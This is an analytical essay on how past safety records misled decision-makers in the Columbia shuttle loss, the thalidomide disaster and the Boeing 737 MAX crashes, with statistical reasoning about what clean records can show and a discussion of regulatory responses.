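After Challenger, NASA redesigned its reviews, and the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or retired early. The shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss, which has a 42% chance of happening if the risk of loss is 1 in 100 per flight. On many of those flights, foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank and struck the shuttle. The design did not allow for this, but crews kept returning safely, and engineers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing another seven people. A few days later the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, said "We were comfortable with it" as he held up a similar piece of foam and doubted that it could have been the cause.

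Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. The board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the accident's causes. Columbia is probably the best evidence for her view of Challenger, because different managers made much the same mistake under rules that NASA had rewritten to prevent a second accident.

NASA's safety staff later used 30 years of flights and a detailed risk model to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at different points, starting with its first launch. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) reports that the risk changed in steps as flights accumulated, instead of declining smoothly as it does in the usual models of reliability growth. It sometimes rose, for example when engineers gave up safety margin for better performance.

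## Thalidomide: years of sales before anyone counted birth defects

Engineers took the shuttle's boosters apart after almost every flight, so NASA had a record of the damage, though its managers misread it. Nobody kept a comparable record for thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal launched in October 1957. It was sold in 46 countries, and thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had children with missing or shortened limbs. For more than three years, hardly anyone compared the babies' defects with the drugs their mothers had taken, yet companies selling thalidomide argued that so many people had used it that any serious problem would have come to light.

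### What the first tests examined

Grünenthal's researchers made thalidomide while looking for a new antibiotic. It didn't work against bacteria, but it put about 60% of patients to sleep, and rats and mice survived very large doses. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) traces the company's safety claims to the rodents' survival.

In the first paper on the drug, in 1956, Grünenthal's researchers reported that doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill mice. A dose of 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, a barbiturate sedative, killed half of them. This looked like an advantage because people could kill themselves with barbiturates. *Sleep Regulation with Thalidomide*, published in 1960, recommended the drug for patients at risk of accidental or deliberate overdose. "Safe" here meant only that a person was unlikely to die from an overdose.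 But Grünenthal advertised thalidomide as non-toxic, free of side effects and safe for pregnant women.

The animal tests did not justify even the narrower claim. Botting (2002) points out in *The History of Thalidomide* that the researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide dissolves poorly in water, so the mice might have survived because they absorbed very little of it. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, raised this possibility in print in 1960. He later gave mice finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution and found it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just started selling a similar syrup as a sedative for children.

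The first clinical report covered 300 patients, with no placebo group and no statement of how long they had taken the drug. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people began taking it. Grünenthal has said that its testing met the standards of the time. Botting disputes this by describing tests of meprobamate, a rival sedative, published two years earlier, which included mating the treated rats and examining their young. This one example shows that a drug company of the 1950s could do such tests, though not that they were routine.

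### Why the harm stayed hidden

Thalidomide deforms an embryo's limbs only if the mother takes it during a span of about 17 days, between 34 and 50 days after the start of her last period. *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014) includes the 1965 study in which Edelgard Nowack worked out these dates from 82 children whose mothers had taken the drug on known days. Children whose mothers took it around days 34 to 38 were born without ears. Doses around days 38 to 43 left children without arms, and the latest doses produced thumbs with an extra joint. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) cites reports that a single 50-milligram tablet taken during this span causes defects in up to half of pregnancies.

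Relevant exposure was therefore much smaller than total sales. In a country with 18 births a year for every 1,000 people, about one person in 1,200 is in the sensitive period of a pregnancy on any given day. If a million people chosen at random took a tablet one night, only about 840 would be at risk of having a child with birth defects caused by the drug. The rest would add to the sales figures without providing any evidence about that risk.

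The babies were born seven and a half to eight months after the dose. By then a mother could easily have forgotten a few sleeping tablets, or not thought them worth mentioning. Some women never knew they had taken thalidomide, because manufacturers mixed it into other remedies without naming it on the label. Since sales were rising, the births doctors saw at any given time reflected the lower sales of many months earlier.

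Doctors also had no system for bringing cases together. The typical defect was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are missing or very short, so a hand or foot grows close to the body. It occurs naturally in fewer than one in 100,000 births, and most obstetricians never see it. A doctor who delivered one such baby could reasonably attribute it to chance. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia and could find no similar case in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children, which went back to 1913. He learned only in 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide. Many other affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, and nobody examined those for a pattern.

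The first known victim was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. She was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, nine months before the drug's launch.

Nerve damage in adults was noticed sooner than birth defects because the people who took the tablets felt the pain and numbness themselves. In October 1959 a neurologist, Voss, asked Grünenthal about three patients who had developed nerve damage after a year on the drug. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although its representatives had been hearing of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Another neurologist submitted a paper on 20 patients, and Grünenthal tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to the drug. The clean record Grünenthal advertised was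 partly a result of not looking for harm, and it was false about nerve damage.

### Why mice gave little warning

Even if the company had tested thalidomide on pregnant mice, it might have missed the danger. According to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* (2021), mice given 4,000 milligrams per kilogram did not have young with the typical defects, while people are sensitive to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

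Biologists have since found much of the reason. In 2010 a Japanese team discovered that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) explains that cereblon belongs to a complex that marks other proteins for destruction, and that a drug bound to cereblon changes which proteins the complex marks. In 2018 researchers showed that thalidomide causes cells to destroy SALL4, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. Inherited faults in the gene for SALL4 cause limb defects so similar that doctors have mistaken them for thalidomide damage. Mouse and rat cereblon differs from the human protein at two points in the region where the drug binds. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* (2020) identifies these differences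 as the reason rodents are insensitive to the drug.

The loss of SALL4 may not be the only way thalidomide causes birth defects. Vargesson's review, which predates that discovery, emphasises damage to newly forming blood vessels, which lack the muscular coat that protects older ones.

Somers first gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits in November 1961, after the drug had come off the market. Within six months he had published the results, which showed that the young had shortened front legs. Other laboratories then reported no effect, often for reasons that had nothing to do with the drug's safety. Some had dissolved it in alkaline solutions, which broke it down before the animals received it. Others may not have known that rats and mice eat deformed pups, usually at night, before anyone can count them. Even when researchers collected rat pups in time, they found twice as many skeletal defects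 if they stained the bones as if they didn't. In rats the drug more often killed the embryos, so researchers saw small litters instead of deformed ones.

Botting has "no doubt" that the tests British experts recommended after the disaster would have caught thalidomide. Those tests required a rabbit as well as a mouse or rat. Botting is defending animal research against its critics, but the rabbit results support the claim. But a company that tested only mice could easily have got another clean result and become more confident in the drug's safety.

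### Frances Kelsey asks for evidence

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In a memoir published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

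Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The FDA's pharmacologist warned that thalidomide might look harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had taken little care over the application because the drug was already a success in Europe. In November she told the company that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did the same each time Merrell sent more material.

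Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor. Four of his patients had developed tingling and cold in their feet and hands after taking thalidomide for a year and a half or more, and they only partly recovered when they stopped. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had also seen the letter, but according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* he did not mention it until Kelsey asked him. In May she wrote to him that Merrell had known of evidence of nerve damage that was "not forthrightly disclosed". Murray complained to her superior that this was "somewhat libelous", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, but her superior backed her.

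The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask Merrell what had happened to women who took thalidomide throughout pregnancy. A few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. Kelsey had also studied the effects of quinine on embryos, and doctors were beginning to learn that fetuses and newborns could not break down some drugs as adults do. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinized some girls.

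Kelsey was wrong about how the drug did its harm. She worried about long exposure, when a single tablet on the wrong day was enough, and she did not expect missing limbs. But she asked the right question, and Merrell had no data to answer it. At a conference Merrell held for its own investigators in September 1961, someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Kelsey recalls that criticism of the FDA stopped as people realised that nobody knew.

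Merrell offered to print a warning on the label but was unwilling to do a study. In a memo of September 26, reprinted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), Kelsey recorded that Murray was pressing for a deadline so that the drug could be on sale by Christmas. He also argued that "had there been any problems with this they would have been observed", because so many people had used the drug. But no one in Europe was systematically asking the mothers of deformed babies what they had taken, so there was almost no chance that widespread use would reveal the problem. German doctors had already noticed a surge in limb defects, but the news had not reached Kelsey.

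Some German investigators, like people in America, were reassured by the other country's supposed clean record. By August 1961 Weicker, a paediatrician, had collected 20 cases and found that five of the mothers mentioned thalidomide. He dismissed the connection because he believed, wrongly, that Americans were using the drug widely without any such births. When he wrote to American medical centres, only Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters, reported any cases.

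### A study from the wrong months of pregnancy

Merrell did have one study of pregnant women. In June 1961 the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published an article under the name of Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, which reported that thalidomide was safe for women who couldn't sleep in the last three months of pregnancy. The sensitive period is over some 20 weeks before that stage, so the study could not have detected the risk to limbs, however many women it followed. Nowack later searched 945 records of malformed children whose mothers said they had taken thalidomide, and found no confirmed case of typical damage from a dose taken only late in pregnancy.

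The FDA did not know about the sensitive period, but it considered a study of late pregnancy insufficient because other women might take the drug for all nine months.

The article was not an honest record even of late pregnancy. According to Cronin's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative*, which draws on two histories of thalidomide, Nulsen testified that a Merrell executive had written it after conversations over golf and elsewhere, and that he himself had kept no proper records. The company had given him 109,000 tablets, which his secretary sometimes left in envelopes in a mailbox outside the office. Nulsen also delivered several babies with defects, including two stillbirths that he called flukes.

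He was one of more than 1,200 American doctors to whom Merrell gave the drug while it waited for approval. They gave it to about 20,000 patients. Merrell told many of these doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA did not learn the scale of this until after the drug's withdrawal, because Merrell had named only thirty or forty investigators. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that at least 207 of the patients, about 1%, were pregnant, so most of this very large "trial" could not show whether the drug harmed a fetus.

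### How doctors made the connection

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered a baby with phocomelia on May 4, 1961. He delivered a second baby with similar limb defects 20 days later and a third on June 8. His hospital had about 4,000 births a year, so at the natural rate it should have seen at most one case every 25 years. The chance of three within five weeks was about one in a hundred million. McBride went through the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug all three had taken. Within days he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also warned Distillers' Australian staff, but the company's London office did not receive the report until November 21. McBride asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost.

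In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz began by investigating two cousins born with birth defects six weeks apart. He and the father of one of them, Karl Schulte-Hillen, advertised in newspapers and drove from house to house looking for more cases. Lenz first suspected a genetic cause, then a poison. One parent gave him a list of ten drugs, but thalidomide wasn't on it. About a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide on general questionnaires, and about half did when he asked about it by name. On November 16, 1961, he set out the evidence in a letter to Grünenthal, and by the end of the month the drug was off the German and British markets.

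Individual doctors had missed the pattern because phocomelia was so rare, but that rarity made the pattern unmistakable once someone counted. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new type of malformation in 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns, while other malformations had not increased. McBride put the usual rate of all birth defects at about 1.5%. At a hospital with 4,000 births a year, an extra 0.17% would raise the yearly total from 60 affected babies to about 67, which could easily be chance. Anyone counting limb defects separately would have seen a much sharper rise. According to Botting, Lenz estimated in August 1961 that severe defects of the long bones had increased tenfold in Hamburg, and probably a hundredfold or more in some towns of the Rhineland and Westphalia. A drug that added the same number of cases to a common defect might have escaped notice for much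 longer.

Lenz later showed a German court a graph in which cases of birth defects rose in parallel with thalidomide sales, with a lag of eight months, according to Time's *Thalidomide on Trial*. East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, seemed to have escaped the epidemic.

Merrell nevertheless called the link a false association, again arguing that such a widely used drug could not have been causing birth defects unnoticed. Some doubters had no commercial interest in the drug. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, still doubted the link because some women had taken thalidomide in pregnancy and had healthy babies, while some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. The sensitive period explained the healthy babies, and the unlabelled mixtures explained many of the denials. For Warkany, the real proof was that the epidemic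 disappeared after the drug's withdrawal. According to The Sydney Morning Herald, the nine defendants at the German trial still maintained that nobody had proved the connection. The courts convicted neither Grünenthal nor any individual.

Estimates of the number of children born with thalidomide damage range from about 8,000 to more than 10,000. We will probably never know the true figure. Up to 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy, and no one knows how many pregnancies ended earlier. Doctors also based their diagnostic criteria on the worst cases, which excluded many children with milder damage. In the United States, the FDA traced 17 affected children, about half of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey did not claim that this count was complete, since doctors had handed out the tablets casually and some patients never learned what they had taken.

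### What the 1962 amendments changed

The American press broke the news of the near miss in July 1962. Within months, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a bill to tighten drug regulation that had been losing momentum.

American companies already had to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. But the law allowed the drug to be sold if the FDA didn't object in time, so an overworked or inattentive reviewer could approve it by doing nothing. The amendments required companies to get FDA approval before marketing a drug, and to show that it was effective as well as safe.

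For the thalidomide case, the new rules on trials mattered more. Before 1962 a company could give an unapproved drug to thousands of people without telling the FDA. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed, it had to submit its animal results and its plans for human tests and name its investigators before testing began, and it had to report alarming side effects at once. The investigators had to keep proper records and obtain patients' consent. These rules made it much more likely that someone would notice harm during a trial, so a report of no problems became better evidence that a drug was safe.

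A requirement to prove that drugs work would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. The old law had already kept it off the American market, though only narrowly. Helen Taussig, the cardiologist who investigated the German cases and brought the evidence to the FDA, was convinced that American regulators would ordinarily have approved it.

### The cost of delayed approval

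Critics of the amendments argue that they delayed useful drugs and prevented companies from developing others. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after them. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments in 1973. He attributed most of the fall to the new law and found little sign that it had improved the average quality of new drugs. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

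Defenders of the law reply that comparing the years before and after 1962 can't isolate its effect. The number of new drugs had already started to fall, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies more cautious under any law. Counting drugs also gives a minor variant of a sedative the same weight as a new antibiotic, so a two-thirds fall in new drugs doesn't necessarily mean a two-thirds fall in medical benefit. These objections weaken Peltzman's estimate, but they don't show that the law's cost was small.

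The objection is strongest against the requirement to prove effectiveness, which takes long, expensive trials. It is much weaker against the checks that would have revealed thalidomide's harm. Somers needed less than six months to produce the defects in rabbits, and asking doctors to keep records costs little.

The critics are right that harm from delay is hard to see. A patient who dies because a drug is not yet on sale looks like any other patient who dies of the disease, and nobody counts such deaths, just as nobody was counting deformed babies in 1960. Kelsey's own decision had a downside of this kind. Merrell argued in April 1961 that thalidomide would save people who overdosed on barbiturates. Kelsey conceded that there was some truth in this, but judged that it did not outweigh what nobody yet knew about the drug.

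Doctors later found unexpected uses for thalidomide. In 1965 a doctor in Israel reported that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and it is now also used to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998, on condition that women taking it use two forms of contraception and have monthly pregnancy tests. In Brazil, where leprosy is more common, patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with the same birth defects.

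## Boeing 737 MAX: a trusted aircraft family and a new control system

Unlike Grünenthal, which claimed safety for a drug that nobody had taken before, Boeing could cite fifty years of flying when it asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the 737 MAX, the twelfth new version of an airliner the agency had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. In both crashes, software that earlier 737s did not have pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

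Before the Lion Air crash, the argument for flying the MAX was based on the 737 family's record and Boeing's analysis of the new parts. After the crash, the argument was that it was an exception and that pilots who knew what to look for would prevent another. Both arguments depended on how pilots would respond to a fault that hardly any of them had seen.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose, which increased the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so the MAX would handle like an older 737. When a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to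 bring the nose down.

Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again about five seconds later if the reading was still high. An alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reports that MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight before the plane crashed.

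Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were unusually high, and it could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where g-forces are normal. Boeing dropped the g-force condition at low speed and let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A single false angle-of-attack reading could now trigger a movement about four times as large. An international panel of aviation authorities, JATR (2019), asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering what could go wrong as MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

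Boeing had completed its analysis of single and multiple failures before this change and did not redo it. In a presentation to the FAA on December 17, 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing maintained that redoing it had not been necessary. The presentation listed other gaps. Engineers had identified false angle-of-attack data as a possible failure but had relied on their judgement instead of analysing it in that assessment. They had considered repeated false activations no worse than a single one, and their table of hazards still described the weaker MCAS.

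The assumption about repeated activations was flawed, because a pilot who undid only part of each movement would end up further out of trim every time. A Boeing employee had noticed this in June 2016. He wrote that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

Boeing concluded that none of these gaps broke the FAA's rules. FAA staff who reviewed the certification of MCAS early in 2019 reached the same conclusion in a draft report. The House committee took this as evidence against the rules, since two aircraft that complied with them had crashed.

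### What the MAX borrowed from older 737s

The FAA approved the MAX by amending the type certificate, or design approval, it had already issued for the 737. This let Boeing concentrate on showing that the changes were safe. Boeing and the FAA had good reason to rely on the older models for much of the rest. According to The Conversation's *Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes an expert explains the issues*, someone would have to take about a million flights on the previous generation of 737s to have a 25% chance of being in an accident that wrecked the aircraft.

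But that record provided no evidence about MCAS, which the earlier models did not have. Boeing's closest precedent was a military tanker, the KC-46, whose version of MCAS compared two sensors. For the MAX, Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the previous 737's speed trim system. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that MCAS was therefore "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful but sent the agency no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. NASA had made a similar mistake when it treated the shuttle's booster joint as basically the same as the Titan's, even though the design had changed.

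Boeing also had a commercial reason to describe new features as old ones. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines would spend less on training. Saying more about a new system that could take over the controls would have made it harder for Boeing to argue that pilots needed little extra training.

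The certification case also relied on an emergency procedure from older 737s. Pilots of those aircraft learn to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer if it does not stop, a fault known as a runaway stabilizer. Boeing treated a false activation of MCAS as another case of this fault. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and react within four seconds. On that assumption, MCAS could safely depend on one sensor because the crew was the backup. A Boeing official told the pilots' union in November 2018 that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

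To pilots, an MCAS failure looked different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which keeps moving, because MCAS stopped and started. The false reading that triggered MCAS could also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that these signs differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer and slowed the diagnosis. Pilots also had little chance of working out the cause, because Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

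In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot faced a false MCAS activation in a flight simulator and took more than 10 seconds to respond. He called the result "catastrophic" because he could have lost the aircraft in a real flight. Boeing recorded the event in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he first heard of it in 2020, while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff.

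One failed test does not give a failure rate, particularly without a count of the successful tests. But a test pilot in a simulator probably had a better chance of recovering than an airline crew with passengers aboard, so the result was a strong reason to test more crews. No test programme can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, but one could have estimated how often crews would fail to recover from this fault. If 300 ordinary crews had met the fault in a simulator without warning and all had recovered, Boeing could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 crew in 100 would fail.

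### How little the MAX's own flights could show

The MAX flew for 17 months without a fatal accident. According to KING 5, a Seattle television station, it had made about 650,000 flights by the time of the second crash. The fleet grew from about 240 aircraft at the first crash, Lion Air 610, to 387 at the second. If the fleet grew steadily and every aircraft flew equally often, about 390,000 of those flights came before the first crash.

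By the rule of three, 390,000 flights without a crash put the upper bound on the crash rate at one in 130,000. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) reports five fatal accidents in 31.5 million jet departures worldwide in 2018, or about one in 6.3 million. The MAX's clean record was therefore compatible with a risk almost 50 times the average.

The MAX went on to crash twice in 650,000 flights, or once in 325,000. An aircraft model with that crash rate would have had a 30% chance of completing its first 390,000 flights without a crash, compared with 94% for an average jet, so the clean record was only about three times as likely for the average jet. Boeing would have needed about 19 million flights without a fatal accident to show that the MAX was as safe as the average. The case for its safety therefore relied mostly on its similarity to earlier 737s,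 and that argument was weakest for the new control system.

### Lion Air as a "one-off"

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must follow. It warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and, as a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019) briefing memo notes, "possible impact with terrain". It told crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure but did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, reasoning that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Three days later, after airlines had asked for more information, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of.

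A single crash is weak statistical evidence that an aircraft is unusually dangerous. An average jet would have had about a 6% chance of at least one fatal accident in 390,000 flights, and with enough new models in service, one of them will have an early crash by chance. But the FAA also knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, as Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in August 2019, confirmed in writing. Although the sensor fault was particular to one aircraft, MCAS would have responded to it the same way in every MAX.

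Even so, senior FAA officials described the accident as a "one-off" when they briefed two leaders of the House committee on February 14, 2019. According to the committee, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues put most of the blame on the Lion Air pilots. Some features of the accident were unusual, just as Florida's cold had been a record before one shuttle flight, and Thiokol had thought such cold was unlikely to recur. Calling a disaster an exception is reasonable when its cause is unlikely to recur or has been removed. Neither was true here, because sensors were bound to fail again and Boeing had not yet changed the software.

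The aircraft had also had a near miss the evening before the crash, when another Lion Air crew flew it with the same fault. They cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators described the flight in a preliminary report in November 2018. The safe landing could reassure people that the procedure worked, but investigators knew of only two crews who had faced the fault in the air, and the other had crashed.

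### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, the FAA completed an estimate of how many crashes to expect if Boeing never fixed MCAS. It used the agency's standard technique, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). As a later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* explains, the basic calculation is a product:

expected deaths = number of times the fault occurs × probability that it causes a crash × deaths per crash

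The FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, even with the directive in force. For a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years, it predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The forecast was 770 times the FAA's threshold for issuing a directive, which was 0.02 crashes.

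Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, objected to the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds to a "cacophony" of alarms (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*). Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than 10 seconds in 2012.

The predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the same calculation would give 154 crashes and about 29,000 deaths over 30 years, an average of one crash every ten weeks.

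The FAA could also have checked its assumption against what had already happened. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes works out to one per 9,350 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet had flown only about 170 aircraft-years before Lion Air 610. The table applies the forecast to the fleet's flying up to each crash, under three assumptions about crews. The figures are rough because they assume steady deliveries.

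| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by October 29, 2018 | Chance of another by March 10, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 60% | 46% |

A crash as early as Lion Air's was about nine times as likely if 1 crew in 10 failed as if 1 in 100 did. But the FAA's 1-in-100 figure was for crews who had read the directive, which the Lion Air crew had no chance to do. The forecast therefore depended on how much the directive improved pilots' performance, which nobody had measured.

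The same arithmetic helps to explain why officials let the MAX keep flying. The forecast of 15 crashes covered 30 years, in which the whole fleet would make more than 300 million flights at the rate the MAX was being used. That amounts to one crash from this cause in about 21 million flights, less than a third of the worldwide rate for all causes. Boeing expected to have a fix by July 2019. If 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault, the chance of a second crash within a few months was small. If 1 in 10 would fail, the chance of one in the 19 weeks that actually passed between the crashes was 11%. The decision to keep the MAX in service depended mainly on the share of crews that would fail, which the FAA had estimated without data on how airline crews handled this fault.

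### The case for letting the MAX fly

Bahrami told the committee's staff that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA counted on them to take certain actions. Relying on pilots is reasonable in general, since no airliner can cope with every failure on its own and crews regularly save aircraft after an engine fails. But crews had not practised for MCAS failures as they do for engine failures, and designers did not have the same decades of experience of how well crews would respond.

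In the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, an FAA representative said that the agency had recognised an unsafe condition from the start, and that such analyses often overstate the danger. According to FlightGlobal, Dickson said the assessment was meant to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS. On this account, the forecast of 15 crashes estimated what would happen if MCAS were left unchanged for 30 years, which nobody intended.

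Boeing added that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until new software was ready. Agreement between two analyses is reassuring only if they rest on different evidence, so the second added little if both relied on the same assumption about how pilots would respond.

The defence would also be stronger if the temporary measures had matched the risk. On January 30, 2019, Boeing proposed to the FAA that pilots learn about MCAS from written material alone, the lowest level of training. It maintained that the system did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". On March 1, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, an FAA official replied that the agency would evaluate the proposal but was concerned that the change might not qualify for so little training.

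The fix was also slower than expected. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the pilots' union that it might take about six weeks. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software. The total risk before a fix arrives grows with each extra week and aircraft, so an estimate based on the planned schedule will be too low if the fix is late.

### From "no systemic performance issues" to grounding in a day

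China and several other countries had grounded the MAX by March 12, 2019, two days after the second crash. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the available data "shows no systemic performance issues" and that it gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. His statement is in the FAA's collected updates on the MAX (FAA, 2021).

If the MAX had been as safe as the average jet, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in 650,000 flights was about 1 in 200, so the crash count alone suggested that it was less safe. It was also unclear what ordinary performance data could have shown about MCAS, because hundreds of thousands of flights had passed without a false sensor reading and so had not tested how MCAS and a crew would respond to one. Only three flights are known to have tested this, and two of them crashed.

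Elwell did not yet have evidence that the third flight belonged in that group. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed the FAA overlaid flight traces from the two crashes, and they matched. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only with the flaps up. Bahrami recalled going straight to Elwell and saying, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA grounded it that afternoon.

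The inspector general later examined the delay. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled a recommendation from its own staff. This clears the agency's leaders of ignoring their experts, but it leaves open whether they were right to wait. Other countries had grounded the MAX until someone could show that the crashes were unrelated. The FAA waited for evidence of a link before grounding it, although it had expected more crashes from MCAS since December. Grounding the fleet unnecessarily for a few days would have cost airlines money, but leaving an unsafe plane in service could have killed another planeload of people.

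### Why the National Academies criticized the method

Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's risk method, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, so their criticisms concern the method in general, but most apply directly to the MAX.

The reviewers found that TARAM could not properly assess how reliably crews would act in a given situation. When data were lacking, analysts relied mainly on engineering judgement to estimate the probability that a fault would lead to disaster. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different assessment he had asked several FAA pilots how likely crews were to respond wrongly to a failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. He said the process "takes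 something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

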